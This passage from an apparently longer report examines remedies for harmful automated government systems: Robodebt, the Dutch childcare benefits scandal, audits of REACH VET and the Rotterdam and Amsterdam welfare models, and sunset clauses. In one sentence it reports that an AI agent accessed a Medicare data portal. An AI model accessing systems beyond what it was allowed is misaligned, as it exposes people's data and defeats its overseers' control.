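The Dutch National Ombudsman recognised the harm two years before the court did. In August 2017 he reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax office had stopped during a fraud investigation into a childcare agency. He called the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation, but could not order it to pay. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published what they and others had found.

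A parliamentary committee publicly questioned ministers and officials in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government but also the courts and parliament, whose members had passed the strict law and demanded tough action on fraud. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but he stayed on as prime minister after the election that March.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them. The government aimed to finish the work in 2027. On that timetable, some parents would still be waiting in 2026, more than five years after the cabinet fell.

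### The parts of a systemic remedy

To find a bad rule, an agency first has to group its appeals by the reason people win. Suppose a tribunal decides 500 welfare appeals a month and people normally win 30 per cent of them. Then one month, 40 of the 500 concern averaging, and people win 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. The overall success rate rises only to 34 per cent, which could be chance. If a clerk records the ground of each appeal, the agency can see that people won 32 of the 40 averaging cases.

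Publishing rulings lets outsiders do the same work when the agency doesn't. If the tribunal had published Carney's first ruling with the person's name removed, any legal aid lawyer in Australia could have copied its reasoning. Removing identifying details takes work, but the tribunal could start with rulings that reject a whole method of calculation.

Neither measure obliges the agency to respond. The agency cannot be required to follow every adverse ruling, because tribunal members disagree, and the department could not have followed both the 431 decisions and the 114. A workable duty would give the agency a fixed time after an adverse ruling, perhaps 60 days, either to appeal to a body whose ruling settles the question for everyone or to stop using the rule. The agency could still defend a good rule against an eccentric decision, but it could not ignore the decision and keep applying the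 rule.

An appeal may take a year, so somebody also needs the power to suspend the rule in the meantime. This is fairly easy to justify for a debt scheme, because the government can collect its money later if it turns out to be right, while a family that has sold its car to pay a false debt may not recover from the loss. Suspending a system that grants help, such as Mrs Novak's, is riskier unless the court also names a substitute.

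After a rule is overturned, the agency has to correct its decisions about people who never complained. Australia's refunds went to about 381,000 people, while 125,000 registered for the second settlement. The two groups had different rights, so the gap doesn't prove that having to register deterred people. But an agency that can find the affected cases in its own records has no good reason to make each person apply.

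Refunds of a known amount are easier to pay automatically than compensation for a lost home or a broken marriage, which somebody has to assess individually. The Dutch government asked parents to come forward, and all of them waited while it worked out which ones it had harmed. It might have paid sooner if it had refunded clear overcharges automatically and required applications only for losses that were harder to assess.

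### Ombudsmen, courts and inquiries compared

Robodebt went through all three kinds of body, though not in an order anyone would have chosen:

| Body | Time taken in the Robodebt case | Who can start it | Power to force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | About three months, in 2017 | Anyone with a complaint, free of charge, or the ombudsman alone | None, only recommendations |
| Court | About nine months from the first test case to the concession, in 2019 | A person with standing and usually a lawyer | Binding orders, though sometimes only for the people who sued |
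| Royal Commission | About 11 months, starting almost three years after the scheme stopped | The government | None, though it can compel evidence |

An ombudsman is the natural first choice because it is fast and free, but its investigation depends on the evidence officials hand over. A court can force a department to comply, but only if the case reaches judgment. The department nearly avoided a judgment by cancelling the debts of the people suing it, an offer that someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. Court orders can also be overturned on appeal. The federal appeals court in Missouri cancelled an order to fix the state's call centre, partly because the order covered people who had not sued.

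A public inquiry can establish who knew what, which neither the Ombudsman in 2017 nor the Federal Court in 2019 did. But politicians decide whether to hold one, and they are more willing to investigate their opponents than themselves. Australia's inquiry came only after the Coalition had lost office.

Neither ombudsmen nor courts were reliably better. In Australia, the Ombudsman accepted an unlawful scheme and a court case helped to end it. In the Netherlands, the Ombudsman was right in 2017 while the highest administrative court was still upholding the rule. This is a good reason to keep several bodies with separate access to evidence, even though they will sometimes investigate the same thing.

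### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how a system worked, and independent experts could examine the system's rules. The report also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but committed only to considering the monitoring body.

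Neither existed three years later. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) page records a public consultation that ended in January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that on 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to carry out both recommendations. An article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards. The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Such a regulator might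 not have stopped Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

The government has moved faster on the older institutions. In October 2024 it replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that raise significant legal or policy questions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has also implemented the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, which included attaching legal advice to proposals and legally requiring officials to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. These changes directly address what Withnell and Wilson did. Enforcement is less certain, since the Ombudsman found in 2026 that the aged-care department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations.

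### Were these failures of automation?

A sceptic could reply that software had little to do with any of this. Officials ignored legal advice, misled the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunal, and they could have done all of this with paper files. Human Services began averaging incomes on a large scale in July 2015, a year before the online system, when staff still handled the cases. In 2017 it added a manual step before raising each averaged debt, but the debts were still unlawful. In the Netherlands, legislators wrote the strict childcare law and judges upheld it.

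Automation extended the reach of the two rules more than this view suggests, though the view is mostly right about where they came from. Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 cases of mismatched income for each tax year. According to the Greens, the scheme sent out that many notices in a week at its peak. A compliance officer who had to telephone Tom's employer would probably have learned when he started work, but the planned savings depended on not making that call. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

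The Dutch case supports the sceptic more strongly. The risk model influenced whom the tax office checked, but staff also targeted families through fraud investigations that did not depend on the model, and the repayment rule caused the ruinous harm. Removing nationality from the model would have spread that harm more evenly, but it would not have made a €10,000 bill for a €500 gap any fairer.

A law that covers only automated decisions would leave a gap. Under such a law, Human Services might have had to explain its online system in 2016 but not the averaging its staff had been doing since 2015. A duty to appeal or stop would have applied to both.

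## Audit: testing the whole system for error, bias and benefit

Courts and ombudsmen usually learn about a bad rule from the people it has hurt. An auditor can find a bad rule that nobody has complained about, and can also check whether a protective system does any good. Appeals reveal little about whether a system helps, because people rarely report that a program made no difference to them.

### What an auditor needs

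An auditor needs a question that evidence can answer and a standard for judging the answer. She could test whether a home-care program gives people with early dementia less help than nurses would, but "Is the program fair?" is too vague to test. Somebody also has to decide how large a gap is unacceptable, preferably before the audit starts, because an agency that already knows the gap is 6 per cent may set the limit at 7 so that it passes.

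She also needs access to the program's code and the data used to build it. She can use the code to check whether the program applies the rules as written, and the data to look for people the designers left out. Lawyers used such data to discover that Idaho had built its budget formula on a fifth of its records. But to tell whether the program's results are right, she has to know what later happened to the people it assessed, or have someone assess them again.

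The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* sorts auditors by their distance from the organisation they examine. First-party auditors work for it, second-party auditors have a contract with it, and third-party auditors come entirely from outside. First-party auditors have full access and can fix a fault before it hurts anyone, but the public has to take the organisation's word for what they found. Third-party auditors are easier to believe, but they usually start after the system has launched and may struggle to get the records they need.

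When the auditor has finished, the agency should have to publish her findings and, by a fixed date, either correct the faults or explain why it won't. Without that requirement, the agency can ignore the findings.

Audits also differ in what they examine. The cheapest is a check of the paperwork, such as whether the agency completed a privacy assessment and trained its staff. To check the model, the auditor runs cases through the program and measures its errors for different groups. To check the effects, the auditor determines whether people are better off than they would have been without the system. A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an agency can complete all the paperwork for a model that has no predictive value, and an accurate model does no good if staff have no time to act on its warnings.

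### When most alarms are false

Suppose a health service runs a program on the records of one million people, of whom 1,000 are truly at risk of suicide. The program detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,000) | 800 | 200 |
| Not at risk (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,790 flags, 800 are correct, or about 7 per cent. The program is correct for 989,810 people overall, so the health service could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 999,000. Overall accuracy is close to useless when a condition is rare, and an auditor should count each kind of error separately.

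Whether 7 per cent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. The program raises about 12.5 false alarms for every correct one. If a nurse phones to ask how the person is, a false alarm takes up a few minutes and perhaps causes some embarrassment. Even if the call helps only one in ten of the people correctly flagged, 80 people benefit and 9,990 receive an unnecessary call, which many health services would accept. If the police instead took everyone flagged to a locked ward for three days, they would detain 9,990 people who were not at risk, some of whom might never again tell a doctor how they felt.

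A second check can justify a stronger response. Suppose nurses talk to all 10,790 people, recognise 90 per cent of those at risk and wrongly judge 5 per cent of the others to be at risk. They would refer 720 people at risk and about 500 who were not, so 59 per cent of referrals would be right. At half an hour each, the conversations would take about 5,400 hours, and the nurses would miss 80 at-risk people whom the program had found.

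Doctors already accept a low chance of finding a case when the intervention is mild. In a test of a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one in 271 people in the highest-risk group returned for treatment after a suicide attempt. In HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning Uses EHR Data to Predict Suicide Attempt Risk*, the researcher, Walsh, compares this with the number of people doctors screen to find one case of abnormal cholesterol or certain cancers. The comparison works if the model only prompts a doctor to ask about suicidal thoughts, but it wouldn't justify anything a patient can't refuse.

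### REACH VET: more care, but no proven effect on deaths

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used the REACH VET program since 2017 to choose patients for extra help. Each month it searches the records of about six million patients and lists the 0.1 per cent at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review the veterans' care and contact them. The VA's head of suicide prevention told reporters that staff explain the elevated risk, offer resources and ask what the veteran thinks (Government Executive, *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

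It is hard to measure the effect of this because the program tends to flag people at their worst, and many would have improved without a call. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by running the algorithm on records from before the launch, to find veterans it would have flagged. They also followed people just below the cut-off in both periods. For each group, they compared the share with a documented suicide attempt in the six months before and after the flag:

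| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the program (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The share fell by 10 percentage points among flagged veterans, but the comparisons suggest that only about 2 of those points were due to the program. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated the effect at 5 points. The groups were similar in age and sex, so it is surprising that the adjustment made such a difference, and the smaller figure is safer. However, staff who watch someone more closely may record attempts they would once have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

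Flagged veterans also completed more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. Those without a recent safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis, were more likely to get one.

Suicide deaths did not measurably fall. Within six months of being flagged, 84 of 30,288 veterans died by suicide (0.28 per cent), against 92 of 36,602 (0.25 per cent) in a comparison group from before the program. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for up to two years. Its best estimates ranged from a 25 per cent higher risk at 12 months to an 8 per cent lower risk at 24, and all were compatible with no effect. The researchers calculated that detecting a 10 per cent difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. So if REACH VET prevents one in ten suicides among the veterans it flags, neither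 study was likely to detect the effect.

The earlier study also covered a period when staff were still learning to use the program. In March 2017 they reached only about a third of flagged veterans. By September 2021 they were trying to contact 99 per cent and succeeding in 89 per cent of those attempts, according to McCarthy's conference slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

Nearly all of these researchers worked for the VA, so this was mostly a first-party audit. They had an interest in a favorable result, but they published a disappointing one on the outcome that mattered most.

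Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, tested the model rather than the program, using data from 2018. In an average month it flagged 6,276 people, of whom three or four died by suicide within 30 days. No model that flagged this many people could have been right about more than 2.8 per cent of them, because there were only 179 suicides a month among all the patients. The model did better when the researchers counted attempts as well as deaths, with about one correct flag in 19.

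The deaths the system missed are more worrying. About 98 per cent of suicides were among patients it had not flagged, so a clinician would be seriously mistaken to take the absence of a flag as reassurance. A VA official told Congress that veterans' care does not depend only on a flag (Government Executive, 2025).

Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that the VA would find three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same cost and effort, if it used a different model and applied it only to recently hospitalised patients. An auditor who compared REACH VET only with doing nothing would miss that possibility.

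### Women and the revised model

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the model's 61 variables. The Markup published the findings in *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), which reports that the model gave preference to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which about one woman in three and one man in 50 report to VA staff. The VA replied that it had considered sexual trauma but found other variables more predictive.

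Even if the VA was right about the statistics, it could still have served women badly. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients who die by suicide are men. A variable that identifies one in five of the women adds one person to the total, while a variable that identifies one in 20 of the men adds almost five. A designer who keeps only the strongest predictors overall will drop the variable that helps identify women.

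Women made up 7 per cent of the flagged veterans in the 2021 evaluation. Male veterans have a higher suicide rate, so that figure alone isn't evidence of bias. Among veterans who died, comparing the proportions of women and men who had been flagged would be more informative. Journalists couldn't make this comparison because the VA refused to release data on flagged veterans without a formal freedom-of-information request.

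The VA introduced a new version in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The developers used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. Neither these results nor the studies of the old version show whether the new model leads to fewer suicide attempts or deaths.

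### Rotterdam: outsiders run the model themselves

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model is one of the few government risk models that outsiders have been able to run themselves, though it protected the welfare budget rather than the people it scored. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to produce documents, while others had investigators come into their homes and reportedly go through the laundry and count toothbrushes.

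Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system. Rotterdam released the source code and eventually the model, but withheld the training data to protect privacy. It sent charts summarising the data instead, and the journalists found that the city had accidentally left the real records, without names, in the file behind the charts.

The journalists could then make two copies of the records, list everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compare the scores. Because nothing else differed, any gap had to come from how the model used sex. They tested each of the model's 315 inputs in this way. Being a woman, a parent or young raised the score, and so did speaking poor Dutch, having money problems or having an addiction.

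The model was also weak. Rotterdam's own evaluation had found it only 50 per cent better than random selection at predicting fraud, which the city defined to include honest mistakes. If random checks found problems in 20 of every 100 households, checks guided by the model would find them in 30. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of its performance, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since ten extra cases are useful to an investigator, but investigators would still find no problem in the other 70 households.

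Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the test. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and says it did so because internal assessments had found bias that the city couldn't remove.

The journalists could show who got higher scores but not whether those scores were wrong, because the city would not tell them which high-scoring people had broken the rules. If women did break the rules more often, their higher scores might be accurate, although the city could still decide that it was unfair to raise a woman's score because of her sex.

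### Amsterdam: a fair model that failed its pilot

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these faults. It spent five years developing Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants and chose a type of model that people could inspect. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the developers adjusted the model to reduce it. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry, lists an ethical guide and assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

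The city then tried the model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the model was no more effective than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. Officials dropped the project as political pressure grew. Lighthouse Reports dates that decision to autumn 2024, while the register gives an end date of September 2023, perhaps because the pilot stopped then.

A correction that works on old files can fail on new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 per cent of migrants and 5 per cent of other applicants. Its designers reweight the old files until both figures are 7 per cent, but as a side effect the model gives more weight to irregular working hours. If more women than men among this year's applicants work irregular hours, the model will wrongly flag more women. Designers who tested only for ethnic bias would miss this.

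European privacy law stopped Amsterdam from giving journalists its data on real applicants. So the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the records and sent back only the totals. Auditors of protective systems could use the same method, since health and child-protection records are at least as sensitive. They would have to trust officials to run the tests honestly, though they could check this in part by including a few questions whose answers they already knew.

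The Smart Check pilot was a fairly successful audit, although Lighthouse Reports treats the project as a failure of responsible AI. The pilot showed that the model was useless before the city came to depend on it, which the assessments on paper had not revealed.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Rotterdam trained its model on people the city had already investigated. This creates what statisticians call the selective-labels problem, in which the records show an outcome only for the cases somebody chose to investigate.

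Suppose investigators have always suspected single mothers and ignored self-employed men. Their files contain hundreds of mothers who made mistakes and no men. A model trained on these files can learn which mothers to suspect, but nothing about the men. If an auditor tests the model on the same files, it will look good because the files leave out the cases it misses.

A protective system can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 flagged veterans include ten who would attempt suicide, and staff prevent four of the attempts. An auditor who sees six attempts will conclude that 94 flags were wrong, when only 90 were. If the designers retrain the model on these results, it will underestimate the risk to such veterans when they get no help. Harris and colleagues thought this had little effect on their figures for REACH VET, since the program's measured benefits were small. It could matter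 more for a child-risk tool such as Allegheny County's, if investigations prevent much of the harm it predicts.

The most direct remedy is to examine some cases at random, whatever their score. If an agency checks 400 randomly chosen unflagged people and finds a problem in 20, it can estimate that 5 per cent of all unflagged people have one, give or take about 2 percentage points. But this means checking people nobody suspects, so the agency should use the least intrusive method that can detect the problem, such as requesting a document instead of visiting the home.

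Random checks work badly for rare events. In the earlier example, the health service's program missed 200 people at risk among the 989,210 it did not flag, or about one in 5,000. A random sample of 400 would probably contain none of them. To find such rare cases, an auditor needs a record that covers everyone. The VA's researchers used national death certificates, which record a suicide whether or not REACH VET had flagged the person.

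Some answers, such as how many hours of help Mrs Novak needs, can't be checked against a later event. An auditor can instead have nurses reassess a sample of people without seeing the program's answer, as in the earlier dementia example, since a nurse who sees "level 3" first may simply agree with it. Having two nurses assess each person is better, because it shows how often nurses disagree. If they choose the same level for 80 per cent of people, a program that matches a nurse 78 per cent of the time agrees with nurses about as often as they agree with each other.

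No agency should leave children in apparent danger at random to see how they fare, but many offices assign cases by rota, and some caseworkers are stricter than others. If the strict ones remove 12 children in 100 and the lenient ones remove 8, a researcher can compare how all the children in each group fare. Any difference should come mainly from the children whom a strict caseworker would remove and a lenient one would not. An agency can also test the effect of the score by hiding it from staff in randomly chosen cases, as Grimon and Mills did in their child-protection experiment.

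### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund uses "audit-washing" for audits that give an organisation credit without a proper examination. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil-rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and how much they had examined, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Even an honest audit can achieve little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners, Facebook (now Meta) hired Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to examine its civil-rights record. In their 89-page final report in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Rashad Robinson, who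 led the civil-rights group Color of Change, said that without action by Facebook the audit was "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy and Cacace were independent enough to criticise Facebook, but no one could make it act on their findings.

Defenders reply that these are reasons to improve audits. When England first required company audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no common standards, established training or organised profession. In the United States, independent audits became established in the financial markets only in the 1930s, after the 1929 crash led Congress to require audited accounts from public companies. The German Marshall Fund hopes that algorithm auditors will follow the same path, with agreed standards and rules on independence and access to data.

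The comparison is only partly encouraging. Enron had an auditor too, and Congress had to tighten the rules again in 2002 after the company collapsed. Fairness is also harder to standardise than accounts. Two experts may measure the fairness of a child-risk score differently and reach opposite conclusions.

Critics can also object that an audit assumes the system should exist. Once officials are discussing error rates, they may stop asking whether the city should score poor people for fraud at all. An auditor can inform that debate by showing what the system achieves, but has no special authority to settle it.

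### One audit or continuous supervision

An audit describes a system at one moment, but systems and populations change. REACH VET ran until 2025 on weights its designers set in 2017. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a review of earlier research, argues that agencies should keep continuous records of their data, model versions, human decisions and corrections, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what happened. The cases it discusses are well-known failures, which show what records were missing but not whether better ones would have prevented the harm.

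The strongest argument for continuous supervision may be that some errors arise between organisations. After the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch government made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating the supervision of algorithms. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) studied two Dutch benefit agencies while this role was being established, using interviews, documents and an engineering method of safety analysis. The agencies exchange data automatically with each other and with other public bodies, and the researchers warned that these organisations may define the same term differently or pass on outdated information.

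For example, one agency might record a man's income before tax while another agency's program treats it as income after tax. Each program works as its designers intended, so an auditor who examined them separately could pass both, and the man would still get the wrong benefit. A supervisor who followed the data from one agency to the other would have a better chance of noticing the mismatch.

Segeren and colleagues also warn against monitoring only a few performance targets. An agency that tracks only speed and cost may consider a program successful when it refuses the wrong people quickly and cheaply. They recommend watching for a wide range of signals and involving citizens, who may notice problems the targets miss.

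Their research doesn't compare supervision with one-off audits, so it can't show which prevents more harm. Segeren was also a research intern at the watchdog during the project and later took a job there. But the study does report that the watchdog had no formal powers of its own at the time and had to rely on other regulators. AUTO-WELF's *Curtail public dependencies of private tech*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, found that audit offices, data protection authorities and equality bodies also often lack the resources or skills to assess automated welfare.

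A permanent supervisor has weaknesses that an outside auditor may not. It deals with the same officials every month and may come to share their view of what is practical. Reporting on its indicators can also become a formality.

An agency could combine the two by continuously tracking a few easily collected figures, such as how often staff override the program, why appeals succeed and whom it flags. A sharp change in any of them, or a new version of the model, would trigger a full independent audit. If overrides rose from 5 to 10 per cent in a month, for example, an auditor could find out whether the program had started making more mistakes or the staff had changed how they used it. Someone would also need the power to suspend the program if it was doing serious harm. Otherwise, the agency could treat the auditor's report much as Facebook treated its own.

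## Sunset clauses: making a system expire unless it is renewed

An agency can ignore an auditor's report because the system keeps running regardless. Under a sunset clause, the system stops on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it.

### The parts of a sunset clause

Suppose a parliament lets software set care levels for people like Mrs Novak, but only for five years. The term has to be long enough to gather and debate the evidence. If staff need a year to get used to the program, evaluators need two years of results and six months to analyse them, and legislators need nine months to debate the findings, that takes four years and three months. A three-year clause would expire just as the evaluators finished collecting data.

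Some questions, such as whether the US veterans' program prevents suicides, take longer to answer than any reasonable expiry date allows. Drafters should therefore ask for something evaluators can measure in time, such as how often the home-care program agrees with nurses.

As with any audit, a sunset clause also has to name an evaluator with access to the records and set a standard before any results arrive. Without a standard, supporters can cite good results as proof that the program works, and still argue for renewal after poor ones by saying it needs more time.

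If nobody acts, the power lapses under a true sunset clause but continues under a review clause, like the one in Canada's directive on automated decisions, even if the review is late. A lapse puts more pressure on legislators, but it can leave new applicants without help unless the drafters name a fallback, such as letting nurses set the levels.

The number of votes needed can matter as much as the default. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, of whom 40 want to keep a system, 45 want to end it and 15 are absent:

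| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The system ends unless most of those voting renew it | Ends, by 45 votes to 40 |
| The system ends unless 51 members vote to renew it | Ends, 11 votes short of renewal |
| The system continues unless most of those voting end it | Ends, by 45 votes to 40 |
| The system continues unless 51 members vote to end it | Continues, 6 votes short of ending |

The members hold the same opinions in every row. The system survives in the last row because each absence has the same effect as a vote to keep it.

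Contracts can also make it expensive to let a system expire. If the department has signed a ten-year software contract at $8 million a year, and must pay half of the remaining fees if it leaves early, a lapse after five years will cost $20 million. The minister can then cite that penalty as a reason to renew. It is safer to end the contract on the same date as the law. The drafters should also decide whether the department must delete the data it has collected, and whether it may keep using a model trained on that data.

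### Sunset reviews in the American states

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, after the campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea. Under that law, regulatory agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. Thirty-six states had passed sunset laws by 1981.

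Common Cause counted about 1,500 reviews in the first few years, and legislators abolished roughly one agency in five. Many of the abolished agencies were small, such as boards that licensed a single trade. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and attracted lobbyists for the regulated trades, who often wanted to keep their boards. In a survey published in 1990, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them.

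Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own professional staff, reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. An agency stays open only if the legislature then passes a bill to continue it. Over more than four decades, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 more to other agencies. Roughly four in five reviews have ended with the agency continuing, usually with some changes to how it works.

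These figures don't show how well the reviews work. A high survival rate could mean that the commission is timid, or that most agencies do something useful. Some agencies may also have corrected their faults because they knew a review was coming, and a count of closures would not include those improvements. The commission itself estimates that its work has saved far more money than it cost, but legislators might have made some of the same changes anyway.

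Texas handles the practicalities of expiry better than most. When the legislature does not renew an agency, the agency normally keeps its full powers for another year to finish its business. Its records and property then pass to another part of the state government, and the state must still honour the agency's contracts and debts.

The Texas record also shows that politicians can use the renewal of a valuable body as leverage. In 2017 legislators ended their regular session without extending the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody seriously wanted to stop licensing doctors, but Dan Patrick, who presided over the Senate, had held back the renewal bill to force votes on other matters, including a restriction on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session, in which legislators extended the board but did not pass the bathroom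 bill.

In 2019, Texas legislators failed to agree on a bill to continue the state's plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open by executive order, using disaster powers connected with Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017. The board therefore kept operating without the legislature's renewal, and the legislature lost the decision that the sunset clause was supposed to give it.

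### What temporary laws are good for

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little at the start and can learn before they vote again. A temporary law may also be easier to pass, since opponents have less to lose. But its supporters must win a majority again at each renewal, and interest groups get another chance to bargain or lobby.

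Some invented figures show where the benefit comes from. Suppose a new protective system has a 70 per cent chance of producing a net benefit of $10 million a year and a 30 per cent chance of doing net harm worth $20 million a year. If legislators never revisit it, its expected value over ten years is $10 million:

(0.7 × $100 million) − (0.3 × $200 million) = $10 million

If the law expires after five years and a good evaluation lets legislators renew it only if the system is beneficial, the expected value rises to $40 million, because a harmful system runs for half as long. If they renew it without looking at the evidence, the figure goes back to $10 million, minus the cost of the vote. If they always let it lapse because they can't agree, the figure is $5 million, because this halves both the benefit and the harm. A sunset clause is therefore worth little unless the evidence can change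 how legislators vote.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A sunset clause limits how long a law lasts, and the law may cover the whole country from the start. An experimental law tries a rule on a limited scale to find out whether it should apply more widely. Ranchordás defends both against the objection that people need permanent laws to plan their lives, but she expects legislators to evaluate such laws properly and explain why they extend or end them.

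The EU passed a temporary exemption to cover a gap while it negotiated a permanent law, whereas France set up a trial to find out whether a technology worked. Both have lasted much longer than legislators first planned.

### The EU's exemption for scanning private messages

Some email and messaging companies scan users' private messages for images of child sexual abuse and for signs of grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse them. On 21 December 2020 these services came under the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that protects the confidentiality of communications, and the scanning lost its legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while other companies, including Google and Microsoft, continued.

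In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let companies scan. It was due to expire on 3 August 2024, and legislators hoped to have a permanent law by then. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one in May 2022, but negotiations dragged on.

The European Parliament's civil liberties committee agreed to extend the exemption, but only until 3 May 2025. According to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, its members emphasised that this should be a one-off. The final deal moved the date to 3 April 2026. European Interest's *Child sexual abuse online* quotes Birgit Sippel, the German Member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, as saying that the tight deadline was a way of "applying pressure on the Council", where national governments vote.

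The pressure didn't produce quick results. Parliament had been ready to negotiate the permanent law since November 2023, but the Council adopted its position only in November 2025. That position left out mandatory scanning orders, which put the Council in conflict with both the Commission and Parliament, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the existing law by another two years, changing only its end date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives "Not applicable" under consultation, expert advice and evaluations of the existing law. The Commission also did no impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no "materially different policy options".

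On 11 March 2026, MEPs voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension, until 3 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, companies could have looked only for images already identified as abuse or flagged as suspicious, and could have scanned only users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with such material. MEPs also wanted to exclude messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read.

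The Council backed the Commission's text without amendment, and talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later MEPs rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) confirms that the exemption would therefore expire after 3 April. Many of the MEPs who had supported a limited extension evidently preferred to let the exemption expire rather than renew it in a broad form.

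### How the July voting rule changed the outcome

Roberta Metsola, the president of Parliament, raised the lapsed exemption with national leaders on 18 June. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) describes her address as a call to move ahead without delay. On 2 July the Council adopted a text that would restore the old rules until April 2028, and sent it to Parliament for a second reading.

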